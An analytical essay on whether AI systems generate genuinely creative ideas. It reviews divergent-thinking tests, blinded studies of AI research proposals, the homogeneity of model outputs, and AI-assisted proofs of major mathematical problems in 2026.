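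Programs can change their own rules. A genetic algorithm makes random changes to a program and keeps the versions that score best. Boden describes how a team at the University of Sussex used one to develop electronic circuits that would oscillate, and ended up with a primitive radio. The circuit picked up a signal from a nearby computer monitor, and it depended partly on a soldering iron that someone had left plugged in. It met the target in a way that none of the researchers had imagined. But the algorithm could not recognise a radio, and people had to work out what it had made.

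The hard part is choosing which changes to keep. The artist Karl Sims wrote a program that could put one picture-making program inside another, so its images often looked nothing like those they came from. According to Boden, the program changed too much to sustain a style, and people who tried to steer it were soon disappointed. William Latham, a sculptor, allowed only small changes and got images that he could not have imagined himself but that were still recognisably in his style. Sims's program broke rules much more freely than Latham's, but its results were less useful to an artist.

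Wolf's argument would be wrong if models working on ordinary problems regularly identified false assumptions that specialists shared, and later research proved the models right. Occasional successes would not be enough, since a model that doubted everything would sometimes be right by luck. It would also count against his argument if a model introduced a concept that researchers adopted in their own work. A correct proof of a famous conjecture is not enough, because people chose the conjecture, but it could be if the proof built a new theory.

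## How AI ideas compare with human ideas in experiments

New theories are too rare to study in an experiment, so researchers compare people and AI models on smaller tasks. Some take about two minutes, such as listing unrelated words. Others require a complete research proposal, which specialists then score or even carry out. The short tests let researchers compare models with tens of thousands of people, but the proposals are much closer to real science.

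### Tests of divergent thinking

Divergent thinking is the ability to find many different answers to an open-ended question. A common test, the Alternative Uses Task, asks for unusual uses of an everyday object. For a brick, building a house is an ordinary answer, and using it as a paperweight is a more creative one. Scoring is slow and subjective because people usually have to judge each answer.

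The Divergent Association Task needs no judges. It asks for ten common nouns that are as different from each other as possible. A program then looks up each word in GloVe, a table that gives every word a list of numbers, called a vector, based on the words it tends to appear with. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If *c* is the average cosine over all the pairs of words, then

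score = 100 × (1 − *c*).

Researchers often use only the first seven valid words, which make 21 pairs. An average cosine of 0.2 gives a score of 80, and most scores fall between 50 and 100. "Rosemary" and "prickle" are further apart than "shoes" and "soccer", so they add more to the score.

*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 100,000 people from five English-speaking countries. GPT-4 beat the human average and Google's Gemini Pro roughly equalled it. The other models in the main comparison, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4-turbo, Claude 3 and several small open models, did worse. A wider comparison covered models released between January 2023 and June 2025, so even the newest is now well over a year old. Several beat the average person, but none reached the average of the top half of people.

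That gap is smaller than it sounds. If scores follow a bell curve, the average of the top half is higher than about 79% of all scores. GPT-4's average of 85.6 was higher than 72% of the human scores when the researchers raised its temperature, which makes its choice of words more random. The researchers also chose the top groups by the same scores they then averaged, so some of those people were probably lucky and would do less well on a second attempt.

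GPT-4's rank also depends on how the test is run. *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models* (Chen and Ding, 2023) reported that GPT-4 outperformed 96% of people when it always chose the most probable next token.

Newer models have not clearly improved on these results. In *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave the task 700 times to each of 35 models, including ChatGPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their 26,585 human participants averaged 80.86. The coefficients of their statistical model imply that Kimi 2.6, a large Chinese model, averaged about 83.5, which would be higher than roughly 65% of people's scores. The implied averages are about 78.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 together, and about 75.4 for two versions of DeepSeek V4.

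Larger models did better up to a point. The curve that Zhuo and colleagues fitted peaks at roughly 100 billion parameters and then falls. The decline may not be real, because a curve of that form has to fall somewhere and the researchers used outside estimates for the sizes of the OpenAI and Anthropic models. Still, the results don't suggest that greater size alone will take models past the most creative people on this test.

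Even the human average is uncertain. Hubert, Awa and Zabelina (2024), in *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative*, recorded an average of 76.95 for people, almost four points below the figure from Zhuo and colleagues. The two Claude models score between these two human averages. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) finds that comparisons between people and models contradict each other across the field, probably because researchers use different methods.

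A high score is also weak evidence of creativity. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) points out that the task mainly measures novelty, while a creative idea must also be worth having. People who score well on the task tend to score well on other creativity tests, but the same may not be true of models, which arrive at their answers differently. When Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues tested haikus and film synopses, human writers combined a clearly wider range of ideas than GPT-4. However, that range was also measured automatically, and the people who wrote the haikus were probably more skilled than the general public.

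### Rating research proposals

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) tested a task closer to scientific work, writing research proposals. They paid 49 researchers in language technology $300 each to write one within ten days. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same seven topics, such as reducing bias or improving the factual accuracy of language models. It searched for relevant papers, generated 4,000 short ideas per topic, removed near-duplicates and ranked the rest by comparing them in pairs.

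The researchers had a language model rewrite every proposal in the same style to hide whether a person or an AI had written it, and checked that the human proposals kept their content. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the AI proposals from the human ones were right half the time, no better than guessing. Then 79 specialists wrote 298 reviews without knowing where the proposals came from.

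The reviewers gave the AI proposals an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human proposals 4.84. The difference held whether the researchers counted each review, each proposal or each reviewer as one data point. The AI proposals scored slightly lower for feasibility and slightly higher overall, but those differences could easily be due to chance.

Of the 49 researchers who wrote the human proposals, 37 thought of their idea during the study, and on average the writers ranked their submission in the top 43% of their past ideas. The study therefore compared fairly ordinary proposals, written mostly by doctoral students, with the best that an AI system could pick from thousands. The result is still impressive for a model from 2024.

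The reviews were a bigger problem. When the researchers split the reviewers into two halves, the halves agreed on which proposals were among the best and worst only 56% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Overall scores closely followed how exciting a proposal seemed and had almost nothing to do with how feasible it was.

### What happened when researchers carried the ideas out

In a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to turn the proposals into finished projects. They assigned each researcher one idea at random within their preferred topics, without revealing whether it came from a human (19 ideas) or an AI (24 ideas). The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. Another 58 specialists then reviewed the results, also without knowing the source of the ideas.

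| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, proposed | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, proposed | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost between one and two points on every measure, significantly more than the human ideas. Part of this drop is easy to understand, because a proposal can predict a large improvement, but a finished project shows whether it happened. The drop in novelty scores is more surprising because the central method had not changed. The reviewers apparently judged it differently once they could see a working version.

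The AI ideas lost their early lead after the experiments. The human ideas then scored higher on all four measures, but 43 projects are too few to establish that they were better. Most of the differences are statistically significant if every review is counted separately, but several reviews of one project are not independent evidence.

The rules may also have lowered some ideas' scores. Participants could change details such as the choice of data, but not the method itself. In ordinary research, people drop or improve a method that fails, so a good starting idea might do worse in this study than it would elsewhere. The same rule applied to the human ideas, though, and their scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness barely changed.

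### Proposals that matched existing papers

Reviewers can also call an idea novel because they don't know someone has already published it. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to assume that AI-written research documents were copied and to look for the sources. The 50 documents were 36 new proposals made with the system from the first study, four that Si and colleagues had published as examples, and ten papers by another system, the AI Scientist.

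The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (the method matched earlier work step by step). A 4 meant that a large part of the method came from two or three papers without credit. Twelve documents, or 24%, received a 4 or a 5 that the earlier papers' authors confirmed. The total was 18, or 36%, when counting cases where those authors could not be reached. Two of the four published examples were among the confirmed cases.

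The experts considered only papers from before Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training ended, so the originals could have been in its training data. They could not tell whether it had copied the methods or arrived at some of them independently. An automatic check for copying had removed only about 1% of the proposals. The check searched for similar papers by keyword, which works badly when a proposal describes an old method in new words.

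Gupta and Pruthi did not run the same search on human proposals, so nobody knows how many of those had close precedents. People also reinvent published methods. In 80 of the first study's 298 reviews, which covered both human and AI ideas, reviewers linked to existing papers to argue that a proposal wasn't new. The missing figure matters for comparing novelty scores, because if far fewer human proposals than AI proposals had close precedents, the AI system's lead may have come largely from reviewers not recognising its sources.

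### Scientists judge ideas drawn from their own papers

All of these research ideas concerned AI, a subject that features heavily in language models' training data. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, June 2026) reported a much broader study, which used 121,640 recent preprints (papers posted before peer review) in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A model extracted each preprint's background, the puzzle it addressed and the authors' hypotheses. A filter discarded background and puzzles that gave those hypotheses away.

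The researchers then gave the background and the puzzle to 26 models and asked for new hypotheses. Nineteen were ordinary chat models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, five were reasoning models, and two could also search the web at length. The scientists who wrote each paper received five of the most dissimilar AI hypotheses and rated them on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and whether they would adopt them. After removing careless responses, the researchers had 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists.

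That is about one scientist for every 18 papers, and people who answer such requests might be unusually interested in AI. However, those who took part were similar to those who didn't in age, number of publications, citations and past use of AI. A more serious limitation is that the models include o3 and DeepSeek R1 but none of the leading models of late 2026.

Chat models tended to produce similar hypotheses for the same paper. Reasoning models' hypotheses differed more from those of chat models, people and other reasoning models. Having more parameters did not alone explain this difference, so working through the problem seems to have helped. The researchers could not establish whether reasoning models explored a wider range of hypotheses than people did.

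Every model was also less likely than people to propose a null hypothesis, which claims that one thing has no effect on another. Scientists seldom publish null results, so few appear in the models' training data. These results can be valuable, since a laboratory that knows a treatment has failed elsewhere can try something else. The researchers hadn't asked for null hypotheses, and the models might well have produced them on request.

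The scientists preferred hypotheses that resembled their own. Bao and colleagues measured this resemblance with a cosine, much as in the word test. When the cosine rose by 0.1, ratings rose by about 0.34 points for probability and 0.23 for feasibility, and fell by 0.32 for novelty. Willingness to adopt the idea rose by 0.13 points, even among ideas with the same quality ratings. A one-point increase in the probability rating raised willingness to adopt by 0.31 points, and the same increase in the novelty rating raised it by 0.12.

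This could be a bias against unfamiliar ideas, or it could be because the scientists had already done the research. If their data supported a hypothesis, they had good reason to think a similar one was probably true, and they already had the equipment and skills to test it. Either way, a system trained to please such raters will learn to offer more of what they already believe, and its most unusual ideas may go unused.

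The scientists did not rate their own hypotheses and the AI ones in a blind comparison, so the study cannot establish whether the AI ideas were better or worse than human ideas. Social scientists rated the quality of AI ideas lower than other scientists did. Senior scientists were less willing than junior scientists to adopt AI ideas, even when both groups rated them equally highly.

The ratings also provide a test for automatic critics, such as the one in Gwern's daydreaming loop. General-purpose models were poor judges, and their scores never correlated above 0.35 with the scientists', where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Bao and colleagues then trained a fairly small model on the scientists' ratings. Given two biology hypotheses, in 69% of cases it picked the one the scientist had rated more novel. By comparison, peer reviewers agreed about which of two conference papers was better only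 61% of the time. Such a critic could help sort ideas, but it learns scientists' prejudices along with their expertise.

### When everyone gets the same ideas

All of these comparisons judge ideas one at a time, but a group of individually good ideas can still be disappointing if they are nearly all the same. In the word test, "ocean" appeared in more than 90% of GPT-4-turbo's lists and "microscope" in 70% of GPT-4's, while the most common word among people, "car", appeared in 1.4% of lists. Researchers have called models' tendency to give similar answers an "artificial hivemind", in the title of a 2025 paper.

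The system that wrote research proposals had the same problem. Si and colleagues showed it the titles of its earlier ideas and told it not to repeat them, yet only about 200 of every 4,000 ideas were distinct. Such repetition greatly weakens the case for making many attempts. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, 5,000 independent attempts are almost certain to include a success, but if only 5% of them are distinct, the chance falls to 22%.

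People who use the same models can also produce more similar work. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) found that help from AI made individual short stories better but also more similar to each other. This helps a writer who wants one good story, but an editor who wants a varied collection may be worse off.

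In a Nature paper, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a similar trade-off, linking AI use to more influence for individual scientists but a narrower range of topics overall. One possible cause is that chatbots repeat themselves. Another is that AI methods work best where there is plenty of data, so scientists who use them may crowd into the same well-documented topics.

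Bao and colleagues examined whether research had narrowed, using 39 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. They represented each paper as a point and measured the points' average distance from their centre. After ChatGPT was released in November 2022, the range of medical research grew at first and then shrank. The share of papers that reported no null results, which had been falling, rose sharply in both fields. The timing fits an effect of AI but doesn't prove one, because medical researchers, for example, were also moving on from the pandemic in those years.

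Similarity also makes mistakes harder to correct. Suppose that *n* studies estimate the same quantity, each with a typical error of 1, and that *r* is the correlation between their errors. The typical error of their average is

√(*r* + (1 − *r*) / *n*).

If 100 studies are independent, their errors are uncorrelated (*r* = 0) and the typical error of their average falls to 0.1. If they all rely on the same model and *r* is 0.2, it falls only to 0.46, and a thousand more studies would barely reduce it. Bao and colleagues built a simulation on this principle, in which AI speeds up research but gives studies the same blind spots. A mixture of people and AI worked best in the simulation, with less AI in fields that already had many studies. That result depends on the errors they assumed, which nobody has measured.

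### A better average and a worse best idea

Suppose that five people working alone produce ideas rated 2, 4, 5, 6 and 9 out of 10. With help from the same AI model, they produce ideas rated 6, 6, 6, 7 and 7. The average rises from 5.2 to 6.4, but the best idea falls from 9 to 7. The second set of ideas would suit a company that needs a decent idea from every employee. The first set might be better for a scientific field, because one excellent idea can be more useful than any number of fairly good ones.

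The loss grows with the number of ideas. If their quality follows a bell curve with average *m* and standard deviation *s*, the best of *n* ideas has a quality of about *m* + *ks*, where *k* is 1.54 for ten ideas, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand. The table compares varied ideas (average 5, standard deviation 1.5) with more uniform ones (average 6, standard deviation 0.8).

| Number of ideas | Best of the varied ideas | Best of the uniform ideas |
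|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 7.3 | 7.2 |
| 100 | 8.8 | 8.0 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 8.6 |

These figures are invented, and the proposals in the first study by Si and colleagues did not follow the pattern. The AI proposals' overall scores varied slightly more than the human ones, and the best AI proposal scored 7.5, compared with 6.67 for the best human proposal. But these scores were for ideas on paper, and the AI system had already removed its duplicate ideas and selected the ones it ranked highest. Ideas with similar content can also differ in quality. The experiments provide strong evidence that models repeat themselves, but much weaker evidence that this makes their best research ideas worse.

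Some of the repetition is avoidable. A higher temperature made GPT-4's word lists more varied, and reasoning models produced a wider range of hypotheses. Switching to another company's chat model may help less, since Bao and colleagues found no sign that models from the same company were more alike than models from different companies. Artiles and colleagues took another approach, searching for ideas that a research community is likely to overlook.

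## What AI has found in mathematics

Repeated ideas do less harm in mathematics than in most subjects, because one correct proof is enough. Between May and November 2026, AI systems produced or helped to produce results on four well-known problems about points in the plane, the flow of fluids and the distribution of prime numbers. The amount of human help varied widely, and mathematicians still disagree about how new the methods were.

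### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when *n* points are placed on a flat sheet. A square grid is the natural place to start. If neighbouring points are one unit apart, each point away from the edge has four others at that distance. Counting four for every point includes each pair twice, so the grid has about 2*n* pairs.

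A shrunken grid does better. A step of *a* squares across and *b* squares up has length √(*a*² + *b*²), so twelve different steps have length 5: four straight ones and eight slanting ones, such as three across and four up. If we shrink the grid until these steps are one unit long, there are about 6*n* pairs. Twenty-four steps have length √325, which gives about 12*n* pairs. Larger grids have room for longer steps, and some lengths have more steps still, but the gain is very slow. The best grids are known to give at least

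*n*^(1 + *c* / log log *n*)

pairs, where *c* is a constant. The exponent sinks towards 1 as *n* grows, and Erdős conjectured that no other arrangement could do substantially better.

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal general-purpose models had proved him wrong. According to ScienceAlert, the model used tools from algebraic number theory to show that, for infinitely many values of *n*, some patterns have many more unit-distance pairs than the grid. The two fields are already linked in the grid, where we can treat the point (*a*, *b*) as the number *a* + *bi*, with *i*² = −1. The length √325 has so many steps because the prime factors of 325, which are 5 and 13, can be factored further in this number system. For example, 5 = (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*). Algebraic number theory studies this system and much more complicated ones.

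Mathematicians had generally thought the conjecture was true, and small examples gave them no reason to doubt it. Days after the announcement, the American mathematician Will Sawin used the same line of reasoning to get a better result. Even his version reportedly beats the grid only from around 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ points, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe, so nobody could have noticed the pattern by drawing it.

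People at OpenAI chose the problem and wrote the prompt, which they published with an account of the model's reasoning. ScienceAlert calls it the first major open problem that AI has solved with minimal human help after the prompt. In comments that OpenAI published with the paper, Fields medalist Timothy Gowers wrote that he would have recommended it to a leading journal "without any hesitation" if a person had submitted it. The Canadian mathematician Daniel Litt called it "the first result produced autonomously by an AI that I find interesting in itself".

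Gowers also pointed out that many of the necessary ideas were already in the literature. Melissa Lee, the mathematician who wrote the ScienceAlert article, thinks an expert with a few hints could probably have reached the same proof. That is easier to believe in hindsight, because a hint to try algebraic number theory would have given away the connection. Still, Sawin understood the argument and improved on it within days, so at least one person could follow the connection once it was pointed out, even though people had missed it for 80 years.

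### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth, one of its seven prize problems. On 8 September OpenAI announced that its agents had found a flow that breaks down, with its speed becoming infinite in a finite time while an outside force pushes the fluid.

People were close behind, and by some measures ahead. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) recounts that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had posted related results hours earlier. He obtained them with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who worked in a personal capacity. They built on an approach that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. Buckmaster had Lean proofs of the three results he published, but held back a fourth, on a variant of the Navier–Stokes equations,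 because its verification was unfinished.

The two sides also argued over credit. According to the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Buckmaster alleged that the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked for a competitor. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory".

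OpenAI wrote its whole proof in Lean, so the main doubt is about the theorem's statement. The official statement of the Clay problem allows an outside force in an example of breakdown. But OpenAI's theorem doesn't cover a fluid with no outside force, and mathematicians were still disputing in the autumn whether it answered the original question. In late November, Hindustan Times still counted only one of the seven Clay problems, the Poincaré conjecture, as solved.

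This result is weaker evidence of independent creativity than the unit distance proof. An anonymous commenter on the Computational Complexity post argued that the hardest part of research is knowing which problems are within reach and which approach to try, and that people had already worked this out for Navier–Stokes. Buckmaster and Alpöge's results support this argument.

### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

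The other two results concern prime numbers. To measure how primes are spread out, mathematicians often give every power of a prime *p* the weight log *p* and every other number the weight 0, then add up the weights as far as some number *X*. They write the total as ψ(*X*). Up to 10, for example, the numbers 2, 4 and 8 add log 2 each, 3 and 9 add log 3 each, and 5 and 7 add log 5 and log 7, for a total of about 7.8. The total stays close to *X* itself:

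| *X* | ψ(*X*) | Gap between them | √*X* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.8 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 94.0 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 996.7 | 3.3 | 31.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 999,586.6 | 413.4 | 1,000 |

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, amounts to the claim that the gap never grows much faster than √*X*. Riemann stated it in terms of the zeta function,

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + …,

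which he extended to complex numbers. Some zeros of this function are easy to find, and he thought that all the others had a real part of exactly 1/2. If *θ* is the upper limit of those real parts, the gap grows roughly like *X*^*θ*. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis says only that *θ* is less than 1. The difference can be very large. At *X* = 10²⁰, a *θ* of 0.5 means a gap of around 10¹⁰, whereas a *θ* of 0.9 would allow one of around 10¹⁸. Even so, before October 2026 nobody had proved the claim for any *θ* below 1.

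OpenAI released a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis on 6 October, along with hundreds of other results. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) gives a count of 377, while Understanding AI gave 706. Roberts reports in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* that some of the papers later needed correction or withdrawal. The quasi-Riemann paper was the most important in the release. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University told Roberts that a person who had proved the result would have won an instant Fields Medal. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told Quanta Magazine that most consequences of the full Riemann hypothesis already follow from the weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis.

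The proof came with a 199-page explanation, also written by AI, and number theorists soon worked through the argument. Mathematicians had long expected such a proof to need new concepts, but they found none in it. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Dunn and Radziwiłł had pioneered some of the techniques. Jonathan Keating of Oxford told Hindustan Times that the proof uses many things people had "toyed with" but had perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together.

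Of Keating's three explanations, only a lack of mental capacity would put the connection beyond an unaided person, and the specialists who unpacked the proof within two weeks evidently had enough capacity to follow it. If people lacked courage, they could have found the proof by taking a risk on an unpromising idea. If they lacked foresight, a good suggestion might have been enough.

### The Riemann hypothesis

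In August 2026 Anthropic published a partial result on the zeros of the zeta function in a paper that names Claude (2026) as its author. The paper credits Claude with the argument and its verification. Jarred Sumner posed the problem and guided the investigation, and Alpöge and Ralph Furman independently rederived the result. Anthropic describes the result as an unintended by-product of a request to tackle the Riemann hypothesis.

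Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis on 20 November. He and Claude had also proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that mathematicians use to study primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13, … Keating considers this "vastly more important" than the original problem. The result does not automatically extend to wider families of functions.

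The work took about six weeks. The newsletter thezvi notes that Alpöge's timeline starts with an argument about a "Stepanov determinant" in OpenAI's release of 6 October. OpenAI's AI therefore seems to have supplied a starting point for work done with another company's AI.

### From Stepanov to a chain of lifts

Sergei Stepanov's 1969 argument solves a simpler problem that resembles the Riemann hypothesis. The problem is to show that, in a number system with only *q* elements, the number of solutions to an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ + *x* + 1 differs from *q* by no more than about √*q*.

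Stepanov constructed a polynomial that is zero at the solutions, and repeatedly so. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros if we count each one as many times as it repeats. For instance, (*x* − 1)²(*x* − 3)² has degree 4 and two zeros, each of which counts twice. If each of *N* solutions is a zero that repeats *m* times, then *Nm* ≤ *D*, and so *N* ≤ *D*/*m*. With some further work this leads to a bound of the form

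*N* ≤ *q* + *c*(*m* + *q*/*m*),

where *c* depends on the equation. If *q* is about 10,000, the expression in brackets is 1,010 for *m* = 10, 200 for *m* = 100 and 1,010 again for *m* = 1,000. The best choice is *m* = √*q*, which gives an error of the right size.

Stepanov differentiated the polynomial to show that a zero repeats. Nobody can differentiate a whole number in the same way, so the argument does not carry over directly. But in the 1850s, Pafnuty Chebyshev used divisibility by primes to estimate how many primes there are up to a given size. For example, there are 184,756 ways to choose 10 things from 20. That number is divisible by every prime between 10 and 20, and so by their product, 11 × 13 × 17 × 19 = 46,189. It is also less than 4¹⁰, or about a million, so the product must be too. This limits how many primes there can be, but only roughly, because each prime counts just once.

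Alpöge and Claude used a chain of theta lifts to make the primes count many times. A theta lift is an established operation that turns one automorphic form, a highly symmetrical function, into another with different symmetries. Each lift serves the same purpose as one more repetition in Stepanov's polynomial.

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has explained the argument in 15 steps. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* summarises a central idea, which is that the proof constructs objects that must be divisible by very high powers but cannot be very large. These requirements are hard to meet together, because a whole number divisible by 1,000 is at least 1,000 unless it is zero. If the distribution of the primes differed too much from what is expected, the two requirements would contradict each other.

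A longer chain tightens the bound, but the errors the proof has to control grow roughly with the square of the chain's length. For primes up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of √*X* lifts, or a thousand lifts for *X* = 1,000,000. This matches the best number of repetitions in Stepanov's argument. The proof connects the distribution of primes with elliptic curves, theta functions and automorphic forms.

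### Who did what

Alpöge's contribution began long before the six weeks. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that after leaving Harvard, he named solving the Riemann hypothesis as his dream. In his own account, quoted by thezvi, he planned to combine two quite different ideas from a simplified version of the problem, and steered the work towards a setting where they might apply. He says those ideas "led us to examine" chains of lifts, so he seems to share the credit for that step.

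He credits Claude alone with the length of the chain. He writes that this was one of "tens" of such moments, and that he chose it as the example that would most astonish other mathematicians. He says Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, and warns that his description of the parts outside his expertise, based on a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense".

This account comes from one person, who works for the company that makes Claude and announced the proof the day after the company's shares began trading. The formal proof doesn't depend on his honesty, but the account of how he and Claude found it does. He may exaggerate Claude's part, or his own, since he is also proud of his years of preparation. Transcripts of the work would be better evidence.

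The case is weak evidence of what Claude could do for an ordinary user. Steven Strogatz called Alpöge and Claude "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. The case also doesn't show what Alpöge could have done alone, though his account suggests he would not have finished in 2026.

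### The checks, the prize and a rival proof

The proof runs to about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, and the Lean and Mathlib communities declared it correct the day after its release. Two tools confirmed that all five main theorems are stated as intended, according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a log of the checks, which showed a few extra checks still running on 22 November. Rubinstein repeated the checks separately and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*.

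The communities' statement certified the original Riemann hypothesis. On 29 November, the organisation Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to further functions, but this claim has weaker support. Its Lean files compile, but they assume three results from the literature as axioms, and someone still has to check that these axioms match the published theorems.

The Clay Institute had not decided by early December whether to award Alpöge its prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era", International Business Times Australia reports. The rules require publication in a suitable outlet, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years after publication, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. No journal had published a full account by then, so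 the earliest possible award under these rules would be in late 2028.

Alessandro Masullo's rival human proof is a separate 940-page manuscript. By his own account, it has several problems and is far from ready, thezvi reports. A completed version would show that people could have settled the question unaided. If the attempt fails, we will learn little about human limits, because most attempts on this problem have failed. Many experts spent little time on the hypothesis because they saw no clear way to begin, according to International Business Times, so its 167 years as an open problem did not necessarily involve constant hard work.

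### New theory or a very wide search?

Mathematicians also build theories by inventing concepts that explain why results hold. Hindustan Times gives the example of negative numbers, a concept somebody had to develop before a calculator could subtract three from two. Many researchers had assumed that proving the Riemann hypothesis would require a new theory, so the proof looked like a good test of whether AI can build one.

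The neuroscientist Tony Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, recalls two predictions by Terence Tao, another Fields medallist. In March 2026 Tao said that a problem like this would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between previously unconnected areas. In October, five weeks before the proof appeared, he said that it needed something beyond current AI, and that people and AI together might make progress around 2050.

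The second prediction was clearly wrong, but the first may turn out to be right. A new connection would fulfil it without any new type of mathematics. HeadTopics' Japanese report *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ* also describes Tao's requirement as a condition for a *beautiful* proof. Tao distinguished between solving a problem and explaining it clearly, and gave the example of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Mathematicians proved it by having a computer check a huge number of cases, but still lack a conceptually clear proof.

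Mathematicians who have looked at the Riemann proof have not agreed on how new its methods are. At first glance, Keating thought it used "completely different ingredients" from the quasi-Riemann proof. Tao's early impression was that it draws on the full strength of modern arithmetic geometry and the Langlands programme, a large body of work linking number theory with the study of symmetry. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medallist, said it was too early to tell how much was a conceptual breakthrough and how much came from existing techniques. His caution seems right, because a proof that uses only known tools can still have a new central idea, and specialists have to understand the proof to recognise it.

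Zador thinks Claude found the proof much as Deep Blue won at chess, by searching further than a person could. He argues that every theorem follows from the axioms, so finding a proof means searching a vast tree of possible arguments. He thinks only an AI trained on every field can search across all fields.

The comparison leaves out how selective the search has to be. At 200 million positions a second, Deep Blue could have examined about 7 × 10¹⁴ positions in six weeks. If a mathematician has ten reasonable options at each step, there are 10¹⁵ possible arguments of 15 steps, and this proof has far more steps than that. Claude must therefore have ignored almost every possible path. Choosing which ones to follow takes something like a mathematician's judgement, even if Claude also tries far more paths than a person would.

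Zador also measured how widely the proof ranges across mathematics. He grouped about 30,000 highly cited papers into 35 fields, then sorted the files of five Lean proofs into those fields by file and theorem names. Two of the proofs, the Riemann proof and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, came from work with AI. People had found the other three: the proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem, Carleson's theorem on waves and a recent result by Tao, Gowers and two colleagues.

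His first measure is the effective number of fields. It equals 5 if a proof's steps are spread evenly over five fields, and less if most of them are in one. A common formula for such a measure is

1 / (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + …),

where *p*₁ is the share of steps in the first field. By this formula, a proof with 90% of its steps in one field and 10% in another covers only about 1.2 fields. His second measure is the share of links between different fields, where a link means that one step uses another. The Riemann proof came first on both, with 12 fields and 29% of its links crossing between them.

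Zador stresses that he is not a mathematician. He made the map with Claude's help, and software did all the sorting. The sorting was cruder for Fermat's Last Theorem and Navier–Stokes than for the other three, so comparisons involving those two are less reliable.

The difference could also come from the problems rather than from who solved them, since there are only five proofs. The Riemann hypothesis connects several branches of mathematics, so a human proof might have ranged just as widely. The formal proof may also contain detours. WIRED Japan's *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している* reports Alpöge as saying that it compiles but includes a lot of obvious garbage. Anthropic staff and Claude have since cut it to 76,000 lines. Measuring both versions the same way would give a better idea of how many of the 12 fields the theorem needs.

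A link between fields in Zador's sense may also be one that mathematicians already know. Number theorists routinely use algebra and analysis, and each time they do so in Lean, the software records a link. Zador's figures support the claim that the proof is broad, but they cannot show which of its connections are new.

Reuse would be better evidence of theory building. Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture with new techniques for studying how shapes change, and mathematicians have since applied them to other problems. If number theorists start using long chains of theta lifts in their own work, Alpöge and Claude will have contributed a method as well as a theorem. Axiom Math's extension is an early sign of this, if it holds up.

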